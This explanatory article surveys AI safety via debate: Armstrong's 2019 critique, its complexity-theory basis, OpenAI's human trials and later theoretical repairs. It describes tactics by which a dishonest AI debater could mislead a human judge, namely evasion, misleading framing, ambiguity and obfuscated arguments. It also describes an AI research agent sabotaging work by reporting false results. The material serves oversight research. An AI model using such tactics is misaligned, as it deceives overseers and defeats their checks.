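# Stuart Armstrong's 2019 critique of AI safety via debate

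## The debate proposal and why its authors expected truth to win

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, a human judge decides who won, and the training process rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, described the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that systems that debated well would tell the truth, because an opponent could expose a lie. On 26 August 2019, the researcher Stuart Armstrong posted his objections in "Problems with AI debate" on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Irving and his co-authors had already published many doubts of their own.

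Much AI training relies on human approval. People judge what a system produces, and training makes the behaviour they approve of more likely. This works for tasks that people can demonstrate, and for some that they cannot perform but can recognise, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. It fails when people cannot tell whether an answer is good. OpenAI's blog announcement, also called *AI safety via debate* (2018), gave the example of a system coordinating a large set of industrial robots. In such cases approval may reward answers that only look right, even if the system has no intent to deceive. Irving and Askell pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a system that learns from human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from whatever people call the best answer.

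One remedy is a second system that points out flaws in the first system's answer. But that criticism may also be hard to judge, and so may any flaw in that criticism. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that adding explanations to explanations had long seemed ridiculous to him. DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, changed his mind. If each layer tries to find a flaw in the one before, the process becomes a two-player game, and machine learning had just become very good at those.

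### The game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a "zero-sum" game), so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

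The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The debaters train by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the judge in most games. After training, the user can ask for an answer without running a debate. Nobody assigns either debater to lie, which distinguishes the proposal from a courtroom or a debating society.

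Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska", and the other, Bob, answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

The judge has not compared beaches, prices or February temperatures, or considered Hawaii. The one rebuttal about passports settled the debate because, if Alice is good at this and had a stronger objection to Bali, she would have used it. The full case for Bali is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a single path through it is evidence about the rest when strong players choose each step. For the same reason, a debater may not change answers. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii,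 she has admitted that Alaska lost. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first feels sure.

In a LessWrong thread about the paper, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, asked why Alice would mention the passport at all if she knew that a good reply existed. Irving agreed that the example was too simple and that nobody yet had a satisfying picture of near-optimal debates.

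### The central claim

The proposal depends on a claim in the 2018 paper: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The authors treated whether this is true as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They hoped that if the claim held, honesty would be the Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hoped that ordinary training methods could find this equilibrium and produce systems about as capable as those trained with no safety measures.

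The claim holds only if the judge can correctly settle the last disputed step, even without understanding the rest. The debaters must be able to find the flaws in each other's arguments, and they must be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. The question must also have a better answer, and the difference must come down to something the judge can check. For example, debate cannot help a judge decide how a coin landed if only the debaters ever see it. If a question is too hard, the authors wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that admission.

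*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-authored, still lists reliable human input among the assumptions that an argument for safety through debate would need.

### The analogy with complexity theory

The theoretical support for the claim comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems that such programs can solve on their own make up the class P. If someone else supplies an answer with evidence and the program only has to check it, the class is NP. For example, a completed sudoku grid is quick to check even if it was slow to find.

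In a debate, Alice has an opponent, Bob. Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge H decides who wins. Alice can force a win on question q if some x wins against every reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula and lets the game solve harder problems. PSPACE is the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper's theorem is that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer.

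Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. There are 25 primes between 1 and 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must then say how many fall in each half of the range, and since the true figures are 15 and 10, at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to it, and Alice must split that half the same way. After about seven rounds, they are arguing over a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds. The judge only has to add a few figures and check one number, and Alice's best strategy is to give the true count from the start.

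Irving and colleagues called these arguments only analogies, and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They took the theorem as a reason to think that the judge's limits need not cap what the debaters can safely learn. Encouragingly, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge can decide such debates by inspecting a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

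The theorem, however, assumes a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake, and debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledged in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the honest debater in the original scheme might need exponentially many steps of computation to win. Li, Xun and colleagues recount in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) that some rules do work for debaters with realistic limits, but only for narrower classes of problem.

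Even if a winning strategy exists, a system may not learn it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) complain that most of the theory skips this problem. They also construct problems that a learner can master after d mistakes if every verdict is right, but on which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes. So even rare errors by the judge may do more harm than their number suggests, at least in the worst case.

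### The image experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to argue in sentences, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier trained to identify a digit from a few of its nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% of the time with four.

The two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both declared their digit at the start, then took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge, a classifier, had six (or four). The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. Judge accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. An image counted as a win for the honest debater only if the correct digit beat all nine wrong digits in separate games.

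Much of the gain depended on making the liar declare its position in advance. When the liar could change its position during the game, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. "AI safety via debate" connected this with its theory, since declaring a position in advance reduces the range of arguments that a short debate has to cover.

The result is weak evidence about debates with human judges. The debaters could reveal only genuine pixels, whereas a debate in words allows false statements. The classifier had no prior convictions for a debater to exploit, and it never had to follow a chain of reasoning. The debaters chose their moves by searching thousands of continuations against the same classifier that would judge them, and they had more information than the judge but were not better reasoners. The baseline was random pixels, so the experiment did not test whether two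 opposed debaters work better than one helpful adviser. OpenAI described the experiments as "quite preliminary".

The team also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Each debater could say anything but reveal only one pixel. In informal games the honest debater usually won, by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller patches of the picture. Irving and Askell were wary of drawing strong conclusions from these games, because a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a human liar would struggle for reasons that might not apply to an AI system.

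### What the authors had already conceded

"AI safety via debate" (2018) has a long section headed "Reasons to worry", and much of it concerns the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may never change the judge's mind. The paper suggests majority votes, training, and selecting better judges, but doesn't claim that any of these would be enough.

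Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference, and the judge must decide whether it is valid without knowing what its terms mean. The researchers expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they did not claim to know whether people could judge such an inference.

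Many real judgements weigh several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. The authors proposed that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. This works when the considerations simply add up, but the authors were unsure about other cases. Wei Dai argued that if debates must be short, training will favour answers that short arguments can support, so a system asked to write software might optimise for speed and size over good design. Irving accepted that this bias exists but said it could equally be called a bias towards answers we can be confident of. He left open which description was more accurate.

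The paper was fairly hopeful about manipulation, arguing that a single short sentence probably cannot hijack a person's mind and that Bob can win by exposing the attempt. Wei Dai asked how anyone could know that Bob would spot it in time. Christiano answered that he was "not sold on debate" as a defence against this kind of attack, and that the paper's wording was a compromise between its authors. This seems to me the clearest case of the paper sounding more confident than one of its authors was.

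Irving and colleagues also warned that training through self-play is not guaranteed to settle at the honest equilibrium. It could cycle, with both debaters learning honesty and forgetting how to catch lies because none occur, until one starts lying again and wins. Arguing well might also use up capacity that a less scrupulous developer would spend on the task itself, leaving the safer system weaker. They admitted that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous, but rewarding both debaters for cooperating seemed worse to them because the pair could then agree on a consistent lie.

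Irving and Askell's February 2019 paper described debate as an amplifier: it helps a good judge reach better answers than they could alone, but it may return a strongly biased judge's biases in a more persuasive form. They guessed that a threshold of ability separates the two outcomes, and they did not know whether people are above it. They therefore called for social scientists to run debates with people as the judge and both debaters, on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. The debaters would have to be skilled liars for a win by the honest side to be good evidence that debate favors the truth.

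In one of the team's informal trials, experts debated theoretical computer science, and the lay judge picked the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate on quantum computing, the team let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. The authors warned against treating that debate's transcript as real data.

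Two months later, Irving's talk slides *Safety at OpenAI* (2019) added a difficulty about the debaters. If Alice says that there are no black swans because Bob could otherwise find one, and Bob fails to find one, his failure is good evidence only if he is a strong searcher. The judge may have no way to tell whether he is. Irving wrote that the symmetry of self-play did not seem strong enough to solve this, since one side of an argument can be harder to find than the other. He also called the existence of a threshold for judges mostly an educated guess, and wrote that it feels as if humans are near it. He had tried to model the threshold mathematically but had not found a satisfactory model.

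## Armstrong's objections, one by one

Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Much of his work in 2019 concerned how an AI system could turn a person's contradictory preferences into one consistent set. In March 2018 he had posted "Problems with Amplification/Distillation", about a related training scheme that Christiano had proposed.

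The text of "Problems with AI debate" was not available, so this section does not set out its individual objections. Other sources contain little about them. LessWrong's index page *Debate (AI safety technique)* lists the post as a five-minute read with three comments, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists it in its references. Armstrong discussed debate seven months earlier, on 29 January 2019, in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, and other critics developed their own objections.

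### The January post

Armstrong uses "hellworld" to mean a world of very low value by our own standards, such as one containing huge numbers of tortured simulated minds. A hellworld might look good, even irresistible, on the surface. He asks whether it could be bad in a way nobody could describe to us.

Armstrong thinks a hellworld could exist that no one could describe to a human. Only finitely many things can be described to a person, and far fewer can be described without fundamentally changing that person's values. A powerful AI that wanted to build a hellworld could therefore make the hellish parts too complex to explain. There is no reason to think that all the worlds beyond our understanding are good.

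Armstrong then supposes that the AI is on our side and trustworthy, by which he means that whatever it tells us increases our understanding. It could at least tell us that the world is an indescribable hellworld. He argues that it could do more, because human values are vague and changeable, and calling a world bad by our values assumes some procedure for working out what those values are. The procedure might identify values that never change, reconcile conflicting ones, or extrapolate to what people would want if they knew more. In each case, the AI can name the value that the world violates and the step of the procedure that produced it. If there is no single agreed procedure, it can list the plausible ones and report which of them imply that the world is bad.

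He argues for this almost by definition. Our values come from us, so if nobody could ever summarise to us how a world violates them, even in the most abstract terms, it is hard to see in what sense that world violates them.

Armstrong concludes under the heading "Trustworthy debate is FAI complete". FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older name for AI that reliably serves human interests. "Complete" comes from complexity theory, where solving a complete problem lets you solve every other problem in its class. Armstrong writes that we could avoid hellworlds with a trustworthy AI that debates or plays devil's advocate, if it is also corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. He is "very sceptical" of getting such an AI.

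This is a much weaker endorsement of debate than the heading suggests. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to get true answers from systems that nobody has reason to trust, whereas Armstrong assumes the system is already trustworthy and asks what it could tell us. So he could believe everything in the January post and still think the 2018 proposal fails.

The difference matters most for the shortest summary, "this is an indescribable hellworld". That sentence is extremely valuable from a trustworthy AI. In a zero-sum debate, however, the debater whose opening answer commits it to attacking the world will say this whether or not it is true, so the statement is no evidence. A judge who thought the world was 10% likely to be a hellworld should still think it is 10% likely after hearing it. The fuller summary, "this world violates a value you would hold after long reflection", is better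 only if the judge can check it. But it is a claim about reflection that the judge has not done, and the other debater can deny it.

### What the commenters disputed

Several readers pointed out the same gap. One wrote that if "summarisable" only means that someone can give a trustworthy valuation, the question is whether a trustworthy summariser exists. Another compared a summary to a mathematical proof, which convinces people regardless of who wrote it. On that view, the AI must find the part of the information that shows the result is true. Debate needs summaries that work like proofs, because its judge has no grounds for trusting either speaker. Armstrong's argument shows that a trustworthy AI could say something informative about a hellworld, but not that such a proof exists.

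Another commenter doubted that there is always an explanation of why a bad world is bad. Gödel showed that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given formal system, and the commenter suggested that some bad worlds might be like that. The commenter added that someone can know a work of art is bad without being able to explain why. The reply was that this was the fear behind asking whether the concept made sense. I find the art example more troubling, because many of the judgements people would want from a debate are of that kind, and a debater who can give reasons has an advantage over one who is right but can't explain why.

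One commenter also thought that people could skip the study of values and check a world for suffering. Someone replied that this would be hard, or even impossible, if a superintelligence had deliberately hidden the suffering. The commenter agreed but still thought it would be easier than working out human values first.

The exchange most relevant to judges concerned the claim that few things can be described to us without changing our values. A sceptic asked for evidence and was invited to imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture with values intact. The sceptic suggested that the lecture would change only instrumental values, the things we want for the sake of something else. The reply was that in many areas people have no settled values until someone presents the problem, and then form them partly in response to its wording. The example was an old survey question about letting American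 and Soviet journalists visit each other's countries, where people's answers depended on which half of the question they heard first.

If that is right, a debate about values can go wrong even when neither debater says anything false. The debaters compete over how to frame the question, the more persuasive framing shapes the judge's view, and the verdict then matches the judge's values. Stronger debaters would be better at shaping the judge's view this way. An opponent can offer a rival framing, but no fact determines which framing the judge should have heard first.

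### When the most persuasive answer is false

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute, formalized the general worry mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). They proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. This measure is sensible because training rewards persuasion, so if training works perfectly, users will get the most persuasive answer. It also separates flaws in the rules from flaws in the debaters, since a design that scores poorly will mislead people even if the debaters are flawless.

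Feature debate is a simple model of debate. An invented example shows how the most persuasive answer can be true under one question and false under another. Suppose a bridge hangs on eleven cables, and the question is whether it will stand. The debaters know the state of every cable. They take turns showing the judge one cable each, and they cannot fake what they show. After two turns each, the judge picks the answer that seems more likely.

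Suppose first that the bridge needs all eleven cables, and the judge initially gives each a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others. The judge's estimate of the chance that the bridge stands is then 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. The true answer wins whether or not a cable is cracked. If one is cracked, the honest debater shows it and the estimate drops to zero, and nothing the opponent shows can raise it again. If every cable is sound, the dishonest debater has no crack to show, and after the judge has seen four sound cables, the estimate has risen to 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

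In a variant of this example, the bridge needs only six of its eleven cables to be sound, but it is old, and the judge gives each cable a 40% chance of being sound. Seven are in fact sound, so the bridge will stand, but the judge initially puts the chance of that at 25%. The honest debater shows two sound cables and the dishonest debater shows two cracked ones. The bridge will now stand if at least four of the other seven are sound. The judge doesn't account for how the debaters chose which cables to show, puts the chance of that at 29%, and decides that the bridge will fall.

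Neither debater has said anything false or could have played better. Two more turns each would raise the estimate only to 35%. The honest debater wins in the fifth round, once the opponent has no cracked cables left to show. By then the judge has seen at least nine of the eleven cables, so the debate has saved the judge very little work.

Even a judge who knows that each side picks its best evidence learns only that at least two cables are sound and at least two are cracked, so the estimate in this case stays at about 25%. Strategic reasoning does help with the first question. If the judge there had given each cable only a 90% chance of being sound, seeing four sound cables would have left the estimate at 48%. A judge who took that evidence at face value would have condemned a sound bridge, but one who reasoned that the opponent would have shown a crack if there were one would have got it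 right. The holiday example relied on the same inference.

Different rules would fix the second case too. If the debaters could make claims about totals, as in the game of counting primes, the honest debater would say that seven cables are sound, and the opponent would have to commit to a lower number. After about four divisions they would be arguing over one cable, which the judge would inspect. The most persuasive answer would then be true, even though the facts and the judge's starting beliefs are unchanged.

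Armstrong's objection that a judge's prejudices can decide a debate holds even when the debaters are ideal, but only under some rules and for some questions. Changing the rules works for counting questions because a count can be split into smaller counts until the judge can check one directly. It is far from obvious that the claim "this world violates our values" can be split in the same way.

Kovařík and Carey also saw some grounds for optimism in games. Any two-player zero-sum game can be read as a debate about who is winning, and self-play has been very successful at Go. Few problems are already games of this kind, but some can be recast as one, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* cites earlier work that did so for combinatorial problems and theorem proving. The final position is easy to score in those fields, so we can learn little from them about a human judge.

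### What the judge should reward

In the bridge example, the judge had a clear instruction to pick the more likely answer. The 2018 paper suggested a looser standard, under which the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this in a July 2020 LessWrong post titled "How should AI debate be judged?". He was willing to grant debate's central assumption, but the human judge left him unconvinced that the proposal made sense. He presented this as thinking out loud and acknowledged that he might be missing something basic.

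A judge who could tell which statements were true would hardly need the debate. In practice, the judge must reward what seems true or adopt some substitute, such as ruling against whoever leaves an objection unanswered. Each of these rules defines a different game. Rewarding what seems true gives the judge's existing beliefs more weight, while penalizing unanswered objections would encourage debaters to raise more of them than anyone has time to answer. Demski's concern therefore applies regardless of the debaters' skill, because "the debater who tells the truth wins" describes a hoped-for outcome, not a rule the judge can follow without already knowing the truth.

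The word "useful" causes a separate difficulty. Joe Collman, who helped develop Barnes and Christiano's structured debate rules according to their *Debate update*, titled a January 2021 post "Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question". The 2018 instruction suggests one way this could happen. Suppose someone asks which of two diets is healthier. One debater answers correctly. The other has noticed signs of a treatable illness in the person's records and spends its turns on those. The information about the illness is true and far more useful, so the second debater deserves to win, even if its opening answer about diets is wrong.

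Better debaters make this more likely because they know more things that matter more than the question. Telling the judge to reward only the correctness of the stated answer would remove the incentive in theory, but a human judge would have to hear about the illness and then rule against the debater who mentioned it.

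## How debate researchers answered, and what OpenAI's trials found

Irving, Christiano and Amodei are not known to have replied to Armstrong's post, although LessWrong's index page *Debate (AI safety technique)* lists three comments on it, one of which could be theirs. Debate researchers later studied how a dishonest debater might win and how to stop it. That work is relevant to the general doubts about debate, but it is not a reply to Armstrong.

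### Trials with people as debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Irving, Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes ran the kind of experiment that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had called for, with people as the judge and both debaters. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but mislead most people. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. The honest debater defended the right answer, and the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

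At first the debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had read a single explanation, but the workers rushed. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters did not reliably find the truth. The team then dropped the statistical comparison and tested its rules against the 90% target, which was quicker to measure. Its members mostly debated among themselves, looking for ways to cheat and changing the rules to block them. The trials therefore show which tactics can work, but not how often they would fool a typical judge.

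The simplest dishonest tactic was evasion. Debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to take control of the conversation, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Both debaters state an answer and supporting claims at the same time, then each objects to the other's claims. The next round covers only one of the disputed claims, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

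Misleading framing was harder to block. A dishonest debater could break a problem down in the wrong way and then make true statements about each piece. Honest debaters did worse when they had to attack this framing than when they could build their own case, which simultaneous openings let both sides do. But if each round had to focus on one claim, and every claim was true, the honest debater had nothing to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which answer is better given everything both sides have said, and the honest debater can choose to argue about that instead.

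Debates about probabilities needed a separate scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turns out to be closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Instead of picking a winner, Barnes and Christiano scored each debater on how much probability they gave to what turned out to be true. Under a logarithmic version of this score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points over the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so exaggerating lowers their score on average.

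### Cross-examination

Ambiguity caused the most trouble. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, one side used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one step and the ice plus the air in another. Each step was defensible under one meaning, but no single meaning made both true. Explaining this to a judge took more words than the debaters were allowed.

Counting primes shows how cross-examination deals with ambiguity. There are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater claims there are five, with three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each list looks fine on its own, but 5 is counted twice.

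Under the new rule, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy does not know which half the honest debater will attack. The honest debater can ask it whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and their counts don't add up to the total. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

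Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team devised substitutes. One was to bring in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement and have them answer from there. Another was to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, which relied on both sides acting in good faith.

In the analogy with complexity theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. But it may make training less stable. A debater has an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while staying consistent with its other copies. The team suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium. If so, the original hope that training would settle on an honest equilibrium needs a different justification.

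### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes ran into a deeper problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. The dishonest side relied on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. The honest side had a separate argument based on the impossibility of perpetual motion. Barnes was fairly sure the Bernoulli argument was wrong, but she could not find the faulty step.

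By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that someone could build an obfuscated argument of this kind for every physics question they had studied. Their method works even in pure logic. A debater defending a false conclusion F picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and then claims both A and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so one of them must be false, but neither debater knows which. Splitting each claim again in the same way gives four claims, one of them false, and ten rounds give 1,024 claims.

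Spot checks are almost useless against such an argument. If one step in 100 is wrong, checking a random step finds the error 1 time in 100, and checking ten different steps finds it 1 time in 10. The judge would have to check 50 steps to have an even chance of finding it. If the judge starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one error, finding no error in ten steps should raise the judge's estimate that it is sound from 50% to only about 53%.

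The honest debater can truthfully say that there must be an error somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees one debater defend a complicated argument while the other insists that it contains a flaw but can't point to one. A rule that rewarded this complaint would defeat sound arguments as well as unsound ones.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but to know which one to attack, the honest debater would need to know something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. The honest debater might get around this by explaining that it is easy to test whether a number is prime but hard to find its factors. Debaters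 had no such explanation for the physics arguments. An expert might sense from having solved many problems that an approach was needlessly messy, but a debater cannot easily prove that to a layperson.

The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones were long too. The researchers had written out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already contained around 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between about 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably asking too much. They concluded that debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but only if those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training, or robust to a few errors.

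### Ngo's defence

Less than a month later, Ngo (2021) replied in *Why I'm excited about Debate* that this result was not too discouraging. The physics puzzles were designed to be counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with physics doctorates. Experts might learn to refute the misleading arguments with a few weeks of practice, and nobody had yet shown the transcripts to top physicists with relevant expertise. The debaters also could not make predictions and test them. Ngo argued that people had debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they began to rely on empirical tests.

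He also thought that Barnes and Christiano were asking too much by wanting debate to draw out everything a model knows. Even cooperative people cannot put all their knowledge into words, and drawing out part of what a model knows would still be useful. To prevent catastrophes, debate only needs to reveal that a plan is disastrous. That should be easier than settling every subtle question, because harmful actions have consequences that people can check.

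That last point is weaker for a plan whose first bad consequence is irreversible, since a prediction helps only if someone can test it in time. Ngo's main analogy is a game of Go between superb players. Like the 2018 paper, it relies on each player punishing the other's mistakes, but in an obfuscated argument neither debater can find the mistake. Better debaters might find errors that Barnes could not find, but they could also build harder arguments.

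In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized debate's reliance on a human judge. He argued that people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved against human persuaders, and he expected it to fail against a much more intensive search for persuasive sentences. As an illustration, he supposed that an argument's apparent quality is its true quality plus an error, both normally distributed around zero, and that the error has ten times the variance. An argument with an apparent quality of 11 would then have an expected true quality of 1.

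Ngo largely agreed. He hoped that debate would let people judge more complex arguments, and would fail only after it had helped researchers find a better method. He had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

### Two repairs in theory

One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested making each debater write out a full argument at the start, so that the other could search it for errors. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write down. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem with doubly-efficient debate. One debater sets out every step, the other can dispute any step, and the judge examines only the disputed one. If one of 100 steps is wrong, the second debater checks all 100 and the judge checks one.

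Both debaters can play well with realistic amounts of computation, which the original theory did not guarantee. In a version where human judgements vary at random, the first debater gives a probability for each step's outcome. If the claim being debated is true, an honest first debater can win at least two-thirds of the time against any opponent. This result assumes that small errors in the probabilities do not change the final answer much.

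The drawback is the length of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a piece of software. The system would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate was attractive because it avoided this by following one disputed claim at a time.

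Their own method, first published in 2025, keeps the recursion but changes who has to find the error. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a subclaim, say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and defend that answer in the next round. Suppose she has hidden one error among 100 steps and does not know where it is. Bob gives every step a 99% chance of being true. Whichever step she picks is almost certainly sound, so his estimate is off by only one percentage point. Her reward depends on how far off he is, so she gets almost none.

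A sound argument can fail in the same way. If all 100 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still give each a 99% chance while insisting that exactly one is false. Each of his estimates is only one percentage point too low, so Alice again has no large mistake to attack. The theorem therefore guarantees her a win only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the subclaims can add up to only a limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, a stability value of 4 means that the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. The 100-step chain has a value of 100. But suppose Alice claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, which gives it a value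 of 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low even when her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the error. He needs only moderately more computation than she does, provided that each claim is split into few subclaims. The bound on his computation includes a factor that grows from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten. When no stable argument exists, the method rejects true claims along with false ones, so it becomes less useful before it becomes less safe. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks quickly as the recursion deepens. With a stability value of 4 and five levels of recursion, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096 of the maximum, which might be too small to detect easily in noisy training.

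An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected guarantee for Bob still holds only on average across questions. Li and colleagues removed that limitation in October 2026 with a simpler game, in which Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds. If every claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 subclaims, three levels deep, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim on each attempt, so about 300 attempts would catch it 99% of the time.

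The same researchers proved that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one bad paper among the 50 overturns the majority, so Bob may have to check them all. So for delicate arguments, the obstacle that Barnes and Christiano met in their physics debates is partly a mathematical limit that more skilful debaters will not remove.

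### What a safety case asks of debate

These theorems tolerate some wrong answers, so their value depends on where people use the system. The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The sketch rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays mostly honest during use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Training continues during use to keep the agent honest.

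This requires much less of debate than drawing out everything a model knows would. If 1% of an agent's 10,000 results are false, the company has 100 false results, which may be tolerable if they are scattered and minor, but not if the agent can choose to lie about the result that matters most. The sketch therefore does not cover settings where a single act could be catastrophic. It also leaves open how to ensure that training explores enough strategies to find the honest ones, since a system could avoid trying behaviour that training would reinforce.

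Human error is another gap. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five share a mistaken belief, adding judges who also hold it does not help, and a skilled dishonest debater will steer towards questions where the judges share such a belief. Even if these make up only 1% of all questions, they could decide far more than 1% of debates. Irving addressed the topic in "Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight", posted on 14 May 2025, six days after the sketch appeared on LessWrong.

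### Right verdicts from slanted debates

A debater may be able to manipulate a judge even when the judge is reliable and the verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied a debater that tries both to win and to convey something the judge never asked about. In their example, the judge must decide whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is, but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause.

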